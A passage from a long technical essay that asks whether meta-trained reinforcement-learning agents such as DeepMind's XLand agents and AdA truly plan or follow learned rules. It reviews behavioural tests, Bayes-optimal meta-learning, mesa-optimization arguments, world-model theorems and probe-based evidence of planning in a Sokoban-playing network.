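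A two-step recipe also separates the agents. One pair of objects now makes a slab, and combining the slab with the remaining object makes the goal object. Wrong pairs again do nothing. In the first trial, both agents need three combinations on average, two to make the slab and one to finish. In the next trial, the planner needs only two. The rule-follower tries to repeat the combination that earned the reward, but that combination needs the slab, which doesn't exist yet. The agent has to start over and again needs three on average. To match the planner, it would have to repeat every combination that led to the reward, in order.

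If we keep improving the rule, we may turn it into a planner. Suppose the agent learned in one trial how to make a slab, and in another how to make a ball from a slab and a cube. Its new goal is a ball, and there is no slab. It remembers no sequence that leads from the available objects to the ball. But it could look up which pair made the ball, notice that the slab is missing, and then look up what made the slab. An agent that worked backwards until it reached objects it already had would lay out a sequence of actions, with their predicted results, before its first move. That is planning, but not internal search, because the agent compares no alternatives. Another agent might solve the same task using separate learned rules for recipes of two, three and four steps, and we would need a longer recipe to distinguish it from the planner.

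No behavioural test can rule out learned rules altogether. An agent's behaviour amounts to a probability for each action after each possible history of observations, and a table that stored those probabilities would produce the same behaviour on every test. For XLand the table would be impossibly large, so in practice a test only has to exclude rules that a network could hold. But a short rule can cover a huge number of situations. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion sets of pairs that an agent might already have tried, yet "try an untried pair" covers all of them. A behavioural test can therefore exclude a particular rule that somebody has specified, but there may always be a richer one that passes.

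### Rules that pass for planning in animal experiments

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with the two-step task, a popular test of whether people and animals plan. The subject first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but each leads to the other state 30% of the time. The subject then chooses again in the state reached and may receive a reward, whose probability drifts over time.

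Suppose the subject chooses A, lands unexpectedly in state *b* and receives a reward. A subject that repeats rewarded choices will favour A again, but a planner that knows where each choice usually leads will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to state *b*. Researchers took this switch as a sign of planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that makes the switch without planning. It connects the result of the last trial directly to the next choice, so after a reward in state *b* it chooses B. It doesn't predict where B leads, but on a simplified version of the task the usual analysis would classify it as a planner. Scores don't help much to identify planners either. In the original task, a simulated planner got a reward in 55.7% of trials, and an agent that learned only from whether its choices were rewarded got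 one in 55.8%.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a redesigned task in which the connections occasionally reverse, so that A begins to lead mostly to state *b*. After a reversal, a fixed link between the rewarded state and the next action no longer works. This excludes the rule Akam and colleagues described, but not a rule that also depends on which connections have been common recently. A subject trained through many reversals might well learn such a rule.

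### Why training on many tasks makes the problem worse

Meta-trained agents have ample opportunity to learn rules like these, because their training rewards whatever does best on average over many related tasks. The strategy with the highest possible average, called *Bayes-optimal*, makes the same choices as a perfect planner that starts with the true probability of each task, updates these probabilities after every observation, and considers how useful learning more would be.

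Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how training can produce such choices without producing the planner. In the three-object example, take all the training tasks in which the cube and sphere have just failed. The cube and pyramid are the right pair in half of these tasks, so the agent earns a reward half the time if it tries them next. Its weights come to reflect a probability of one in two, although the agent never calculates it. More generally, if $\theta$ is the identity of the task and $x_{<t}$ is everything the agent has observed before step $t$, the probability of the next observation is

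$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\, P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is a Bayesian calculation that weights the prediction for each possible task by that task's probability given the observations. A network that learns from many examples to predict $x_t$ learns the left-hand side directly, without ever having to calculate the sum.

The simplest example that Ortega and colleagues give is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss is heads is

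$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}$$

where $n_H$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of heads and tails so far. After two heads and one tail it is 3/5, whatever order they came in. The two counts are *sufficient statistics*, a summary that contains everything in the past that matters for the prediction. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM to predict coin tosses, its memory states formed a pattern strikingly similar to the grid of possible counts.

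An agent in the three-object task could likewise store which pairs have failed and link each record to the best next action. It would behave as if it had beliefs and a plan, but the comparison of possible futures would already have happened during training.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal strategy. Ten were prediction tasks, and the other four offered a choice between two slot machines. After training, their LSTMs behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents.

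Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They gave an LSTM and an optimal agent the same history and trained a small network to translate the states of one into those of the other. Then they checked whether the translated states were accurate and led to the same outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked well, but in the other direction the outputs didn't always match. They suspect this is because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state, but they may leave the LSTM in different ones.

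Accurate translation of the states is weak evidence by itself, because it often worked about as well for untrained LSTMs. A random network can keep a record of its inputs that is detailed enough for a translator to recover the counts. The agreement between the outputs is more informative, but it isn't evidence of planning. In the slot-machine tasks, the optimal agent looks up Gittins indices calculated beforehand and picks the machine with the higher index. An LSTM could match this agent perfectly, in both states and behaviour, without comparing possible futures when it acts.

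The theory assumes that the network can represent the optimal strategy and that training finds it. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), it is far from clear that networks with memory meet these conditions. AdA repeatedly searched down the wrong path for the yellow cube, which suggests that its training fell short of the optimum at least in that case. But even a suboptimal policy can be hard to distinguish from a planner's.

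Cautious behaviour is no easier to interpret. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids a destructive pair only if trying it lowers the average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) presents changes to meta-training that also make agents sensitive to risk. Training could therefore produce an agent that is careful with fragile objects but does not plan ahead.

### What small networks turn out to compute

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) studied LSTM agents on two tasks that resemble the three-object example. In one, only one of two slot machines pays out, and the agent has ten pulls. The agent chose its first machine at random, then kept to the one that paid, and earned 9.5 on average. In the other task, the agent searched a corridor for the goal on its first attempt and went straight to it on its second.

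To find out what the memory was for, Alver and Precup trained another agent. They told it which task it was in, but erased its memory after every attempt. It behaved much like the first agent, and from this similarity they concluded that the first agent's memory holds a belief about the current task. Even if they are right, an agent can hold a belief about where a goal is without having planned how to get there. The rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" would also earn 9.5.

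Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the network itself in *From Memories to Maps*. They gave a three-layer Transformer a record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment and asked it for the best action from a given position. In a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward, it did nearly as well as possible if the record contained a single visit to the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy. These shortcuts often passed through positions missing from the record.

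Fang and Rajan found that the agent hardly used any information about the positions along its route, which it would need to plan step by step, even though its shortcuts look like the work of a planner with a map. Its choices depended on memories of positions near its own and near the goal. When they blocked its access to memories of the positions in between, it could still choose correctly. The network appears to give each position coordinates, calculate the direction of the goal and move that way. This works well in an open grid but would probably fail if there were a wall across it.

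The agent solved branching mazes differently. Each maze had 127 positions, but the agent had to choose between the left and right branches at only six of them, all on the path from the entrance to the reward. By default, it headed back towards the entrance. As the network processed the record, it marked the memories that belonged to the path, apparently working outwards from the reward. When the agent had to act, it could check whether any memory of its current position was marked and, if so, read the correct turn from it.

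Similarly, the map machine planned overnight and used only a table the next day. The network works out something like a route and stores it in memory before the agent has to choose. Researchers could miss this earlier computation if they look for planning only when the agent chooses, or mistake the later lookup for planning if they look only at behaviour.

Earlier work, including *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had suggested from behaviour that meta-trained agents plan, but Fang and Rajan conclude that their agent uses neither standard planning nor standard value learning. AdA may be different, because it learned from reward, whereas Fang and Rajan trained their network to predict the optimal action. They also accept that meta-training may produce more typical planning in other settings. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026)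 concerns what these networks can implement, but that doesn't settle the question, because training may not find the same solution.

Behavioural tests can still be useful when the claim is precise. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested networks trained with Fang and Rajan's method and two variants of it. In theory, with enough data and capacity, this method produces a posterior sampler. When choosing among several slot machines, such a sampler picks a hypothesis about them at random, picking more likely ones more often, and acts as if the hypothesis were true.

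A posterior sampler's choices shouldn't depend on the order of past results, or on other details that leave the relevant totals unchanged. They also shouldn't drift in a predictable direction when the sampler continues the sequence with its own predictions. The networks failed the first requirement in every setting. The two variants that could be tested on the second failed it in all but two of their settings. Some failed even though they earned about as much as a true posterior sampler. Networks that Chen and colleagues designed to ignore order still failed the other tests.

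With 5,000 samples in each test, even small deviations can be statistically significant, so the failures don't show how far these networks are from posterior sampling. They are evidence against posterior sampling, which the networks' scores had seemed to support, but they don't identify what the networks compute instead.

### How much can better tests shift the odds?

Someone who thinks that the XLand agents plan could reply that we don't need certainty. If an agent copes with new combinations, responds at once when an outcome loses its value and does better with more time to think, each result makes planning more likely. This is true, and Bayes' rule tells us by how much. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of planning by

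$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{planner})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{learned rule})}$$

where the lower probability is an average over the rules that training might plausibly have produced.

New combinations help distinguish internal search from a learned rule only if their novelty affects how well the rule works. For example, the rule "try an untried pair" works equally well for objects of a colour the agent has never seen, provided the agent can tell them apart.

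The traditional test of planning in animals is to devalue an outcome and see how they respond. Akam and colleagues describe a rat that learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet. Experimenters then make one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness, and let the rat press the levers again without giving it any pellets. A rat that predicts what each lever delivers will avoid the one for the unpleasant flavour, while a rat that has learned only how good each lever is has no reason to prefer either.

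An agent can pass this test without simulating the future if it has stored how often it expects to visit each situation later. This is called a successor representation. *Reward Bases* gives the value of a situation $x$ as

$$V(x) = \sum_y M_{x,y}\, r_y$$

where $M_{x,y}$ is the stored number of expected visits to situation $y$, with later visits counting for less, and $r_y$ is the reward there. Suppose the left passage of a maze leads to food and the right one to water. Once the agent has eaten, $r_y$ falls for the food, and the formula immediately favours the right passage. But if someone reroutes the passages, the stored visits are wrong. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* identifies this weakness: such an agent can adapt to changed rewards but not to changed connections.

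A better test therefore changes the connections. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people learned two sequences of stimuli that ended in different rewards. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the last stimuli of the two sequences, showed people only the later parts, and asked which starting point they now preferred.

Tests using either kind of change would give weaker evidence in XLand, because goals vary between tasks and, for AdA, so do production rules. Training therefore encourages the agents to learn rules for handling such changes.

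Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent did better with extra thinking time. This is harder to explain by a simple lookup, which doesn't benefit from more time. The improvement suggests that the agent goes on computing something useful, but that computation doesn't have to concern future actions. For example, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained a network that learns which computations to carry out in simple choice tasks, where there may be no long sequence of actions to plan. An XLand agent also keeps receiving images while it stands still, so it may do better simply because it has seen more.

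Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a planner passes each test 90% of the time and a learned rule passes 30% of the time. One pass would multiply the odds of planning by three, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. Three passes would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 96%, but only if a rule that passed one test were no more likely to pass the others. A rule rich enough to pass one may well pass them all.

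If one in ten plausible rules is rich enough to always do as well as a planner, then passing any number of tests can multiply the odds of planning by at most ten. Starting from 50%, the probability of planning can't rise above 91%. If half the plausible rules are that rich, it can't rise above 67%. XLand's training is so varied that a fairly large share of the rules could plausibly be that rich, in which case even impressive results would fall well short of proof.

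How strongly a result supports planning also depends on which alternative rules we think of. The chance policy in Fang and Rajan's experiment took a shortcut in 2% of tests, so a single shortcut could favour planning over chance by as much as 50 to 1. But a rule for moving in the direction of the goal also produces shortcuts in an open grid, so a shortcut does little to favour planning over that rule. Fang and Rajan identified this rule by examining the network.

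## Does training on a vast range of tasks force an agent to plan?

Tests of behaviour can't rule out that an agent is following a sufficiently rich learned rule. One might hope to rule this out from the training instead. XLand contains far too many tasks for a network to memorise a solution to each, so an agent that does well across them must have a compact, general procedure. On this argument, the procedure must be search, which means predicting where different courses of action lead and picking the best.

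The argument is right about memorising. But search isn't the only procedure that is both compact and general.

### Could AdA have memorised its tasks?

AdA has 353 million weights, which at 32 bits each hold at most about 11 billion bits. The training pool has 25 billion tasks, so the weights hold less than half a bit per task, which isn't enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question about each. The pool is a tiny sample of the possible tasks, since *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* puts their number at over $10^{40}$.

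AdA trained on only a small part of the pool. The shortest episode is a single trial of 75 steps, so 100 billion steps of training allow at most 1.3 billion episodes. If the lengths and numbers of trials were evenly spread, the total would be closer to 150 million, which leaves about 75 bits to record each episode. The 2021 agent had 2,100 possible actions, so specifying one takes 11 bits. Seventy-five bits would therefore record fewer than seven actions, or less than a second of play.

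But the pool of 25 billion tasks is less varied than its size suggests, because it consists of every pairing of 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. If the network divided its 11 billion bits among these 550,000 worlds and games, each would get about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. That might be enough to store a rough floor plan of every world and a procedure for playing every game. In principle, an agent could then solve a new pairing by combining the stored floor plan with the stored procedure.

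AdA's test results rule this out too. Given enough trials, it did well on most of the 1,000 generated test tasks, whose worlds and games were new to it, so it must have learned something more general than floor plans and recipes.

Whatever AdA learned must also fit in its weights, but the limit of 11 billion bits leaves room for many rules. A rule written in a hundred letters takes up 800 bits as ordinary computer text, so about 14 million would fit. This is only a rough indication of scale, because networks don't store rules as text and can't use every bit of their weights. Still, it suggests that the memory limit is much stronger evidence against a table of solutions than against a large set of learned rules.

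### Short rules that cover many tasks

There are about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers to add, far too many to memorise. Schoolchildren can add any pair using a small table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, without searching through possible answers. We can infer from the huge number of sums that the children know a general method, but not that the method is search.

Alex Altair gives an example closer to XLand in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will eventually reach the exit. This rule works in infinitely many mazes, although the walker has no map and never compares two routes.

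The rule is slow because the walker goes into dead ends and has to come back out. A planner with a map would reach the exit sooner, and XLand rewards agents for being quick, but a planner has no map of an unfamiliar maze. On a second visit, a walker could save almost as much time by remembering and skipping the turnings that led to dead ends.

XLand's tasks also have a lot in common. Every production rule has the same form, and every goal uses the same few relations between objects. This is why the rule "try an untried pair", from the three-object example, covers so many situations. The Adaptive Agents Team describes the task space as "vast, smooth and diverse". If "smooth" means that similar tasks tend to have similar solutions, rules learned in one task will often work in another, which helps an agent that relies on them.

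*What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes when this sort of reliance on similarity fails. An agent with limited memory can't rely on stored responses if the best action differs too much from any blend of them. The post argues that the agent then needs a model of the world.

A few of the hand-authored XLand tasks look like this, including the chasm that trapped the 2021 agent and the Spacer Tool task that AdA couldn't solve. These failures provide no evidence that varied training forced either agent to learn a procedure that works on tasks far outside that training.

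### Why varied tasks might still favour search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for expecting learned search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call it *mesa-optimization* when a trained model is itself an optimizer. In an XLand agent, this could be internal search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits. A process contributes one bit each time it halves the number of remaining possibilities, so choosing one route out of eight takes three bits. Training can make such choices in advance and build them into the weights, or the agent can make them by searching when it acts. Training has to find rules that work across many tasks, while a searching agent only has to work out what to do in its current task.

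A made-up example shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose training can contribute 1,000 bits in total, and building a search procedure uses 600 of them. The procedure then contributes 20 bits of its own on every task, and training divides its remaining 400 bits among the tasks.

| Number of tasks | Bits per task without search | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.4 |

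Tailoring a solution to each task works better than search when there are ten tasks, but search works far better when there are a thousand. Any other procedure that works on every task also benefits from having more tasks. If a shared rule takes 50 bits to build and contributes 20 bits per task, it gives almost 21 bits per task when there are a thousand tasks, slightly more than search does. Variety makes tailored solutions less favourable, but whether it favours search depends on how much better search is than the best shared rule.

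Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be most useful in tasks that branch a lot, such as chess, where each move allows many replies. The production rules in XLand 2.0 branch far less. A player who can see four rules could trigger them in at most 24 orders, and many of those would be impossible because the necessary objects wouldn't exist yet. Moving through a cluttered world involves many more choices, so search might help more there.

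*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also argues that search is a good way to compress a complicated policy. A chess program that searches can be much shorter than a list of the best move in every position. But it takes longer to choose a move, and a network has only a limited amount of computation for each action. The paper presents theoretical considerations for and against mesa-optimization, and doesn't claim to prove that varied training produces it.

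However, *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an argument that machine learning tends to favour policies learned directly from reward over systems with a separate world model and planner, because the heavy computation for a learned policy happens during training. But a policy learned for one reward may do very badly under another. That weakness matters less in XLand, where both agents trained on a great many goals.

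### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Researchers in agent foundations, a mathematical branch of AI safety research, have tried to turn the intuition behind this argument into a theorem. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) explains what he would accept as an answer.

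The conjecture is that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. This is conjectured to become almost certain as the system gets larger or the pressure to perform increases. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a largely separate part of the system that takes in a problem and returns a plan. It needn't list and evaluate every possible action.

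The requirement that steering be robust helps distinguish a planner from a fixed script. One commenter imagines a computer that runs a prepared script and takes over thousands of machines through an unknown security flaw. The computer seems from the outside to be steering the world, but it has no world model and makes no plans. Another commenter replies that the script would stop working once someone fixed the flaw, whereas a planner could look for a different one.

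An XLand agent is much more robust than this script, since it copes with new layouts and goals. But Wentworth wouldn't accept its behaviour as proof of its structure. He gives "zero credit" to theorems that show only that a system behaves as if it had a model or a goal. He also rejects solutions that assume the environment has no hidden state, an assumption that would exclude XLand.

Altair and his collaborators worked on a more formal version. They imagine running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only those that do well and have a short description:

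$$\{\pi : \text{perf}(\pi, t) \geq r \ \text{ and } \ \text{len}(\pi) \leq L\}$$

Here $\text{perf}(\pi, t)$ is how well policy $\pi$ has done across the environments by time $t$, $r$ is the required performance, and $L$ is the maximum length allowed. The length limit rules out giant tables, because a table needs an entry for every history of observations. If each observation is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps.

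Altair hopes that the remaining policies look more and more like planners as the running time and required performance go up and the permitted length $L$ goes down. For AdA, $L$ is about 11 billion bits, which would allow a great many policies that aren't planners. Altair also relies on a wide range of environments to rule out simple tricks such as following a wall. He thinks some version of the idea is probably true, but allows that some policies might reach perfect performance without any agent-like structure. He doesn't yet call it a conjecture, because he hasn't defined terms such as "agent structure" precisely enough to prove or disprove it.

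Even if someone proves a version of the conjecture, the planner may not be a separate part that researchers can find. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a program that starts with a plan and improves it by gradient descent, using sampled models of the world. The program never stores a best model, so it would be hard to separate the modelling from the planning given only its machine code. Flint expects such programs to generally need more computation. If he is right, a network with little time for each action may be somewhat more likely to keep modelling and planning separate.

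### What must a capable agent know about its world?

*General agents contain world models* proves a more limited claim, that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out approximately how the agent's environment behaves.

The goals in this theorem can be sequences of steps, such as "reach the lever, then pull it", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Then

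$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how the extraction works, imagine a lever that opens a door three times in four. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a left button and then pull the lever 20 times, with the door opening at most $r$ times. Or it can press a right button and then pull the lever 20 times, with the door opening more than $r$ times. Its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for.

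A perfect agent presses the right button for every $r$ up to 14, because the door will probably open more than $r$ times. From 15 upwards, it presses the left one. We can therefore estimate the probability that the lever works as 15 out of 20, or 0.75, without looking inside the agent.

A table machine could pass this test. It would need only the entry "right button up to 14, left button from 15", which training could have produced by trial and error. An observer could then recover the probability of 0.75 from the machine's choices, although the machine predicts nothing when it acts. The theorem requires only that the probability can be recovered in this way, and the paper points out that the result doesn't establish that an agent uses its model for planning.

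The estimate is accurate only if the agent can handle long goals. If $P$ is 0.75 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.32 for goals of depth 5, but at most about 0.06 for goals of depth 101. AdA's training tasks require at most four production rules before the final goal, so a depth of 5 is a reasonable comparison. The bound is much tighter for nearly certain outcomes. If $P$ is 0.99, the error at depth 5 is at most about 0.07.

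The paper also shows that an agent whose goals concern only the state immediately after its first action can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. XLand's goals aren't limited in this way, because an agent may need many actions to satisfy them.

### Does the theorem apply to XLand?

The theorem makes several assumptions that XLand and its agents don't meet.

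| What the theorem assumes | What happens in XLand |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the complete state of its environment | The agent sees a first-person image |
| The agent's policy is deterministic | The agent chooses its actions partly by chance |
| Every state can lead to every other state | In XLand 2.0, a production rule can destroy a necessary object for the rest of the trial |
| The environment always follows the same probabilities | In XLand 2.0, production rules differ between tasks |
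| The agent can receive goals that specify sequences and actions | A goal specifies only which predicates must be true at a given moment |
| The agent has a limited failure rate on every relevant goal | Both agents fail completely at some tasks |

Treating the production rules as a hidden part of the state would make the same probabilities apply to every task, but many states would still be unreachable from each other because one task's rules never turn into another's during play.

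*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first two assumptions in the table. Its result holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because the goals used have two alternatives. An agent that tossed a coin between them would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

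XLand meets one requirement of this version, which is that goals concern the true state of the world and not merely what the agent observes. Its simulator checks whether two objects are really near each other. Cifuentes notes that if goals concerned only observations, an agent might not need to know how the world works. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, its best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities.

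But the proof also relies on the agent having unlimited time. After its first action, an agent can have the best possible chance of success by moving at random, because it will eventually reach every state it needs. In the lever example, it would have to choose the correct button but could then act at random until it had pulled the lever 20 times. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if agents were penalised for taking too long. AdA's trials are short and reward early success, so this warning applies to XLand.

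The random wandering also shows how little planning the theorem requires. The agent has to know which of two outcomes is more likely, but it doesn't have to work out how to reach either one.

Some evidence suggests that the 2025 result holds even when agents don't fully meet its assumptions. *General agents contain world models* reports an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes it more plausible that an imperfect XLand agent has a world model, although an environment with 20 fully visible states is far simpler than XLand.

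The same paper describes an earlier theorem that may be closer to AdA's situation, because AdA has to adapt when the production rules change. According to the theorem, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The paper argues that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This gives us some reason to expect AdA to know more about cause and effect than the 2021 agent, but it doesn't give us reason to expect AdA to plan.

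### What no-free-lunch results add

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons 20 times, and only one button gives a reward each time. If all of the roughly one million possible sequences of rewarded buttons are equally likely, the results of earlier choices don't help the agent predict the next rewarded button. A planner, a table machine and an agent that tosses a coin will each earn ten rewards on average.

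Planning becomes useful only if the training tasks share some structure that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. Without that structure, even a million different tasks don't favour planning or learning. The number of training tasks alone is therefore not enough to infer that an agent plans.

Wentworth warns against reading too much into results like the no-free-lunch theorems. It is easy to show that learning is impossible if the environment can be anything at all, but real environments have a great deal of structure. XLand has structure too, since its objects keep their shapes and fall when dropped. The theorems don't rule out that this structure favours planning, but anyone who claims it does has to explain why.

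Whether training on a vast range of tasks forces an agent to plan also depends on the agent's memory and computing power. With unlimited memory, an agent could use a complete table of best actions. With little memory but unlimited time, it could use a short program that searches through all possible futures before every move. When both are limited, the best policy may combine stored rules with a small amount of search, in a balance that depends on how much memory and time the agent has.

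AdA has a lot of room to store rules but only six memory blocks in which to carry out a search, which seems to favour rules. Showing that XLand forces AdA to plan would require a proof that no network of the same size and depth could do as well with learned rules alone. The world-model theorems don't prove this, because they apply to agents of any design and concern only what one can infer from their choices.

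## What did it take to show internal planning in other agents?

Researchers have found planning in at least one kind of trained network by examining its internal activity. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the level unsolvable. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a large advantage.

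The agent's play gave the first signs of planning in 2019, and a partial account of how its network builds a plan followed in 2025.

### An agent that does better when it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan without any parts designed for planning. They built a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer of the network stores a short list of numbers for each square. In one round of computation, a layer updates each square's numbers using those numbers, the numbers of its eight neighbours and a summary of the whole board.

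The version that worked best has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move, which makes nine rounds. The top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer at the next tick, so later rounds can build on the results of earlier ones. AdA's Transformer has no such connection from its top layer back to its bottom layer.

A program generated the levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board. To get harder levels, Guez and colleagues kept only those that a trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts. After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of the ordinary test levels. An agent with an LSTM whose memory wasn't laid out like the board solved 74%, and one with a built-in component for imagining future moves solved 84%. The DRC agent's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, more than it had trained on.

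A good learned rule could also explain success on new levels, but it less easily explains a benefit from extra time. When the team forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Unlike an XLand agent, it sees nothing new while it waits, so the gain must have come from further computation. The agent with the ordinary LSTM did not improve with the extra steps.

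Guez and colleagues deliberately left open what that computation was. They asked how to describe a network that copies a planner almost perfectly, and chose to treat planning as a property of behaviour. They counted an agent as a planner to the extent that it generalises, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. But an agent could use the extra time for computation that doesn't concern future actions, so it could meet all three standards without forming plans.

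### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, with three layers and three ticks, on an 8-by-8 board. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that if the agent planned, it would do so square by square, and defined two facts about each square that depend on what the agent does later:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
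- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each fact has five possible values: four directions and "never". The researchers trained linear probes to read these values from the network's memory. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which shows what is currently on the square.

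Because most squares have the value "never", the researchers used the F1 score instead of plain accuracy. They calculated it for each of the five values and averaged the results:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is how often the probe is right when it guesses a given value, and $R$ is the share of true cases of that value that it finds. A probe that never guesses "up" scores zero for "up", even if "up" is rare. The averages below come from the scores Bush and colleagues list for each value.

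| What the probe predicts | What the probe sees | F1 from the agent's memory (range over three layers) | F1 from the raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3-by-3 patch | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

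Adding the neighbouring squares to the input doubles the score of the probe that uses the raw observation but adds little for the probe that uses the network's memory, so the network has evidently already gathered the relevant information at each square. The raw-observation probe is easy to beat, though, because a linear probe given one square of the board could hardly predict where a box will go. The gap between the probes shows that the network has done a good deal of computation about the agent's future behaviour, but this is not yet enough to show planning.

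When the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Many of these plans contained small mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and the agent usually corrected them later.

The team also tested whether the network instead stores a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes given a whole layer's memory predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes given the board. The network's plan seems more like a map of routes than a list of instructions. It shows where each box should go, but not always which box the agent will move first.

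### Watching the plan change

Bush and colleagues could apply the probes to the network's memory after every tick and follow a plan as it formed. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick. The researchers call this parallelised bidirectional search.

The network also abandoned bad routes. In one level, the shortest route for a box led down through a corridor. Pushing the box in would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. The arrows first followed this route, then shifted over the next few ticks to a longer one that left the corridor open. In another level, the arrows initially led two boxes to the same target. One box couldn't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows for the other box led elsewhere.

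These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and they come from levels the researchers built to make plans easy to see. Two further results don't depend on picking examples. Over 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, and they read its plan after each of the 15 ticks in that time. The plans predicted the agent's eventual behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

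The other result comes from levels with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent can push it onto the target immediately. But this blocks the corridor, and there is another box with its target at the far end. If the network searches backwards from the far end, it should need more time to discover the problem when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. A rule that only recognised the trap would have no obvious reason to take longer for a longer corridor.

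The plans also responded to changes that the agent had not encountered in training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned path, the network formed a new route. It formed routes even on boards from which they had removed the agent, although some of these later faded. But when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept its longer route. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. If so, it searches more reliably for a workable plan than for the best one.

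### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues altered the plan inside the network. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each value $k$, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added this list to the numbers $g_{x,y}$ that the network stores for the square at position $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

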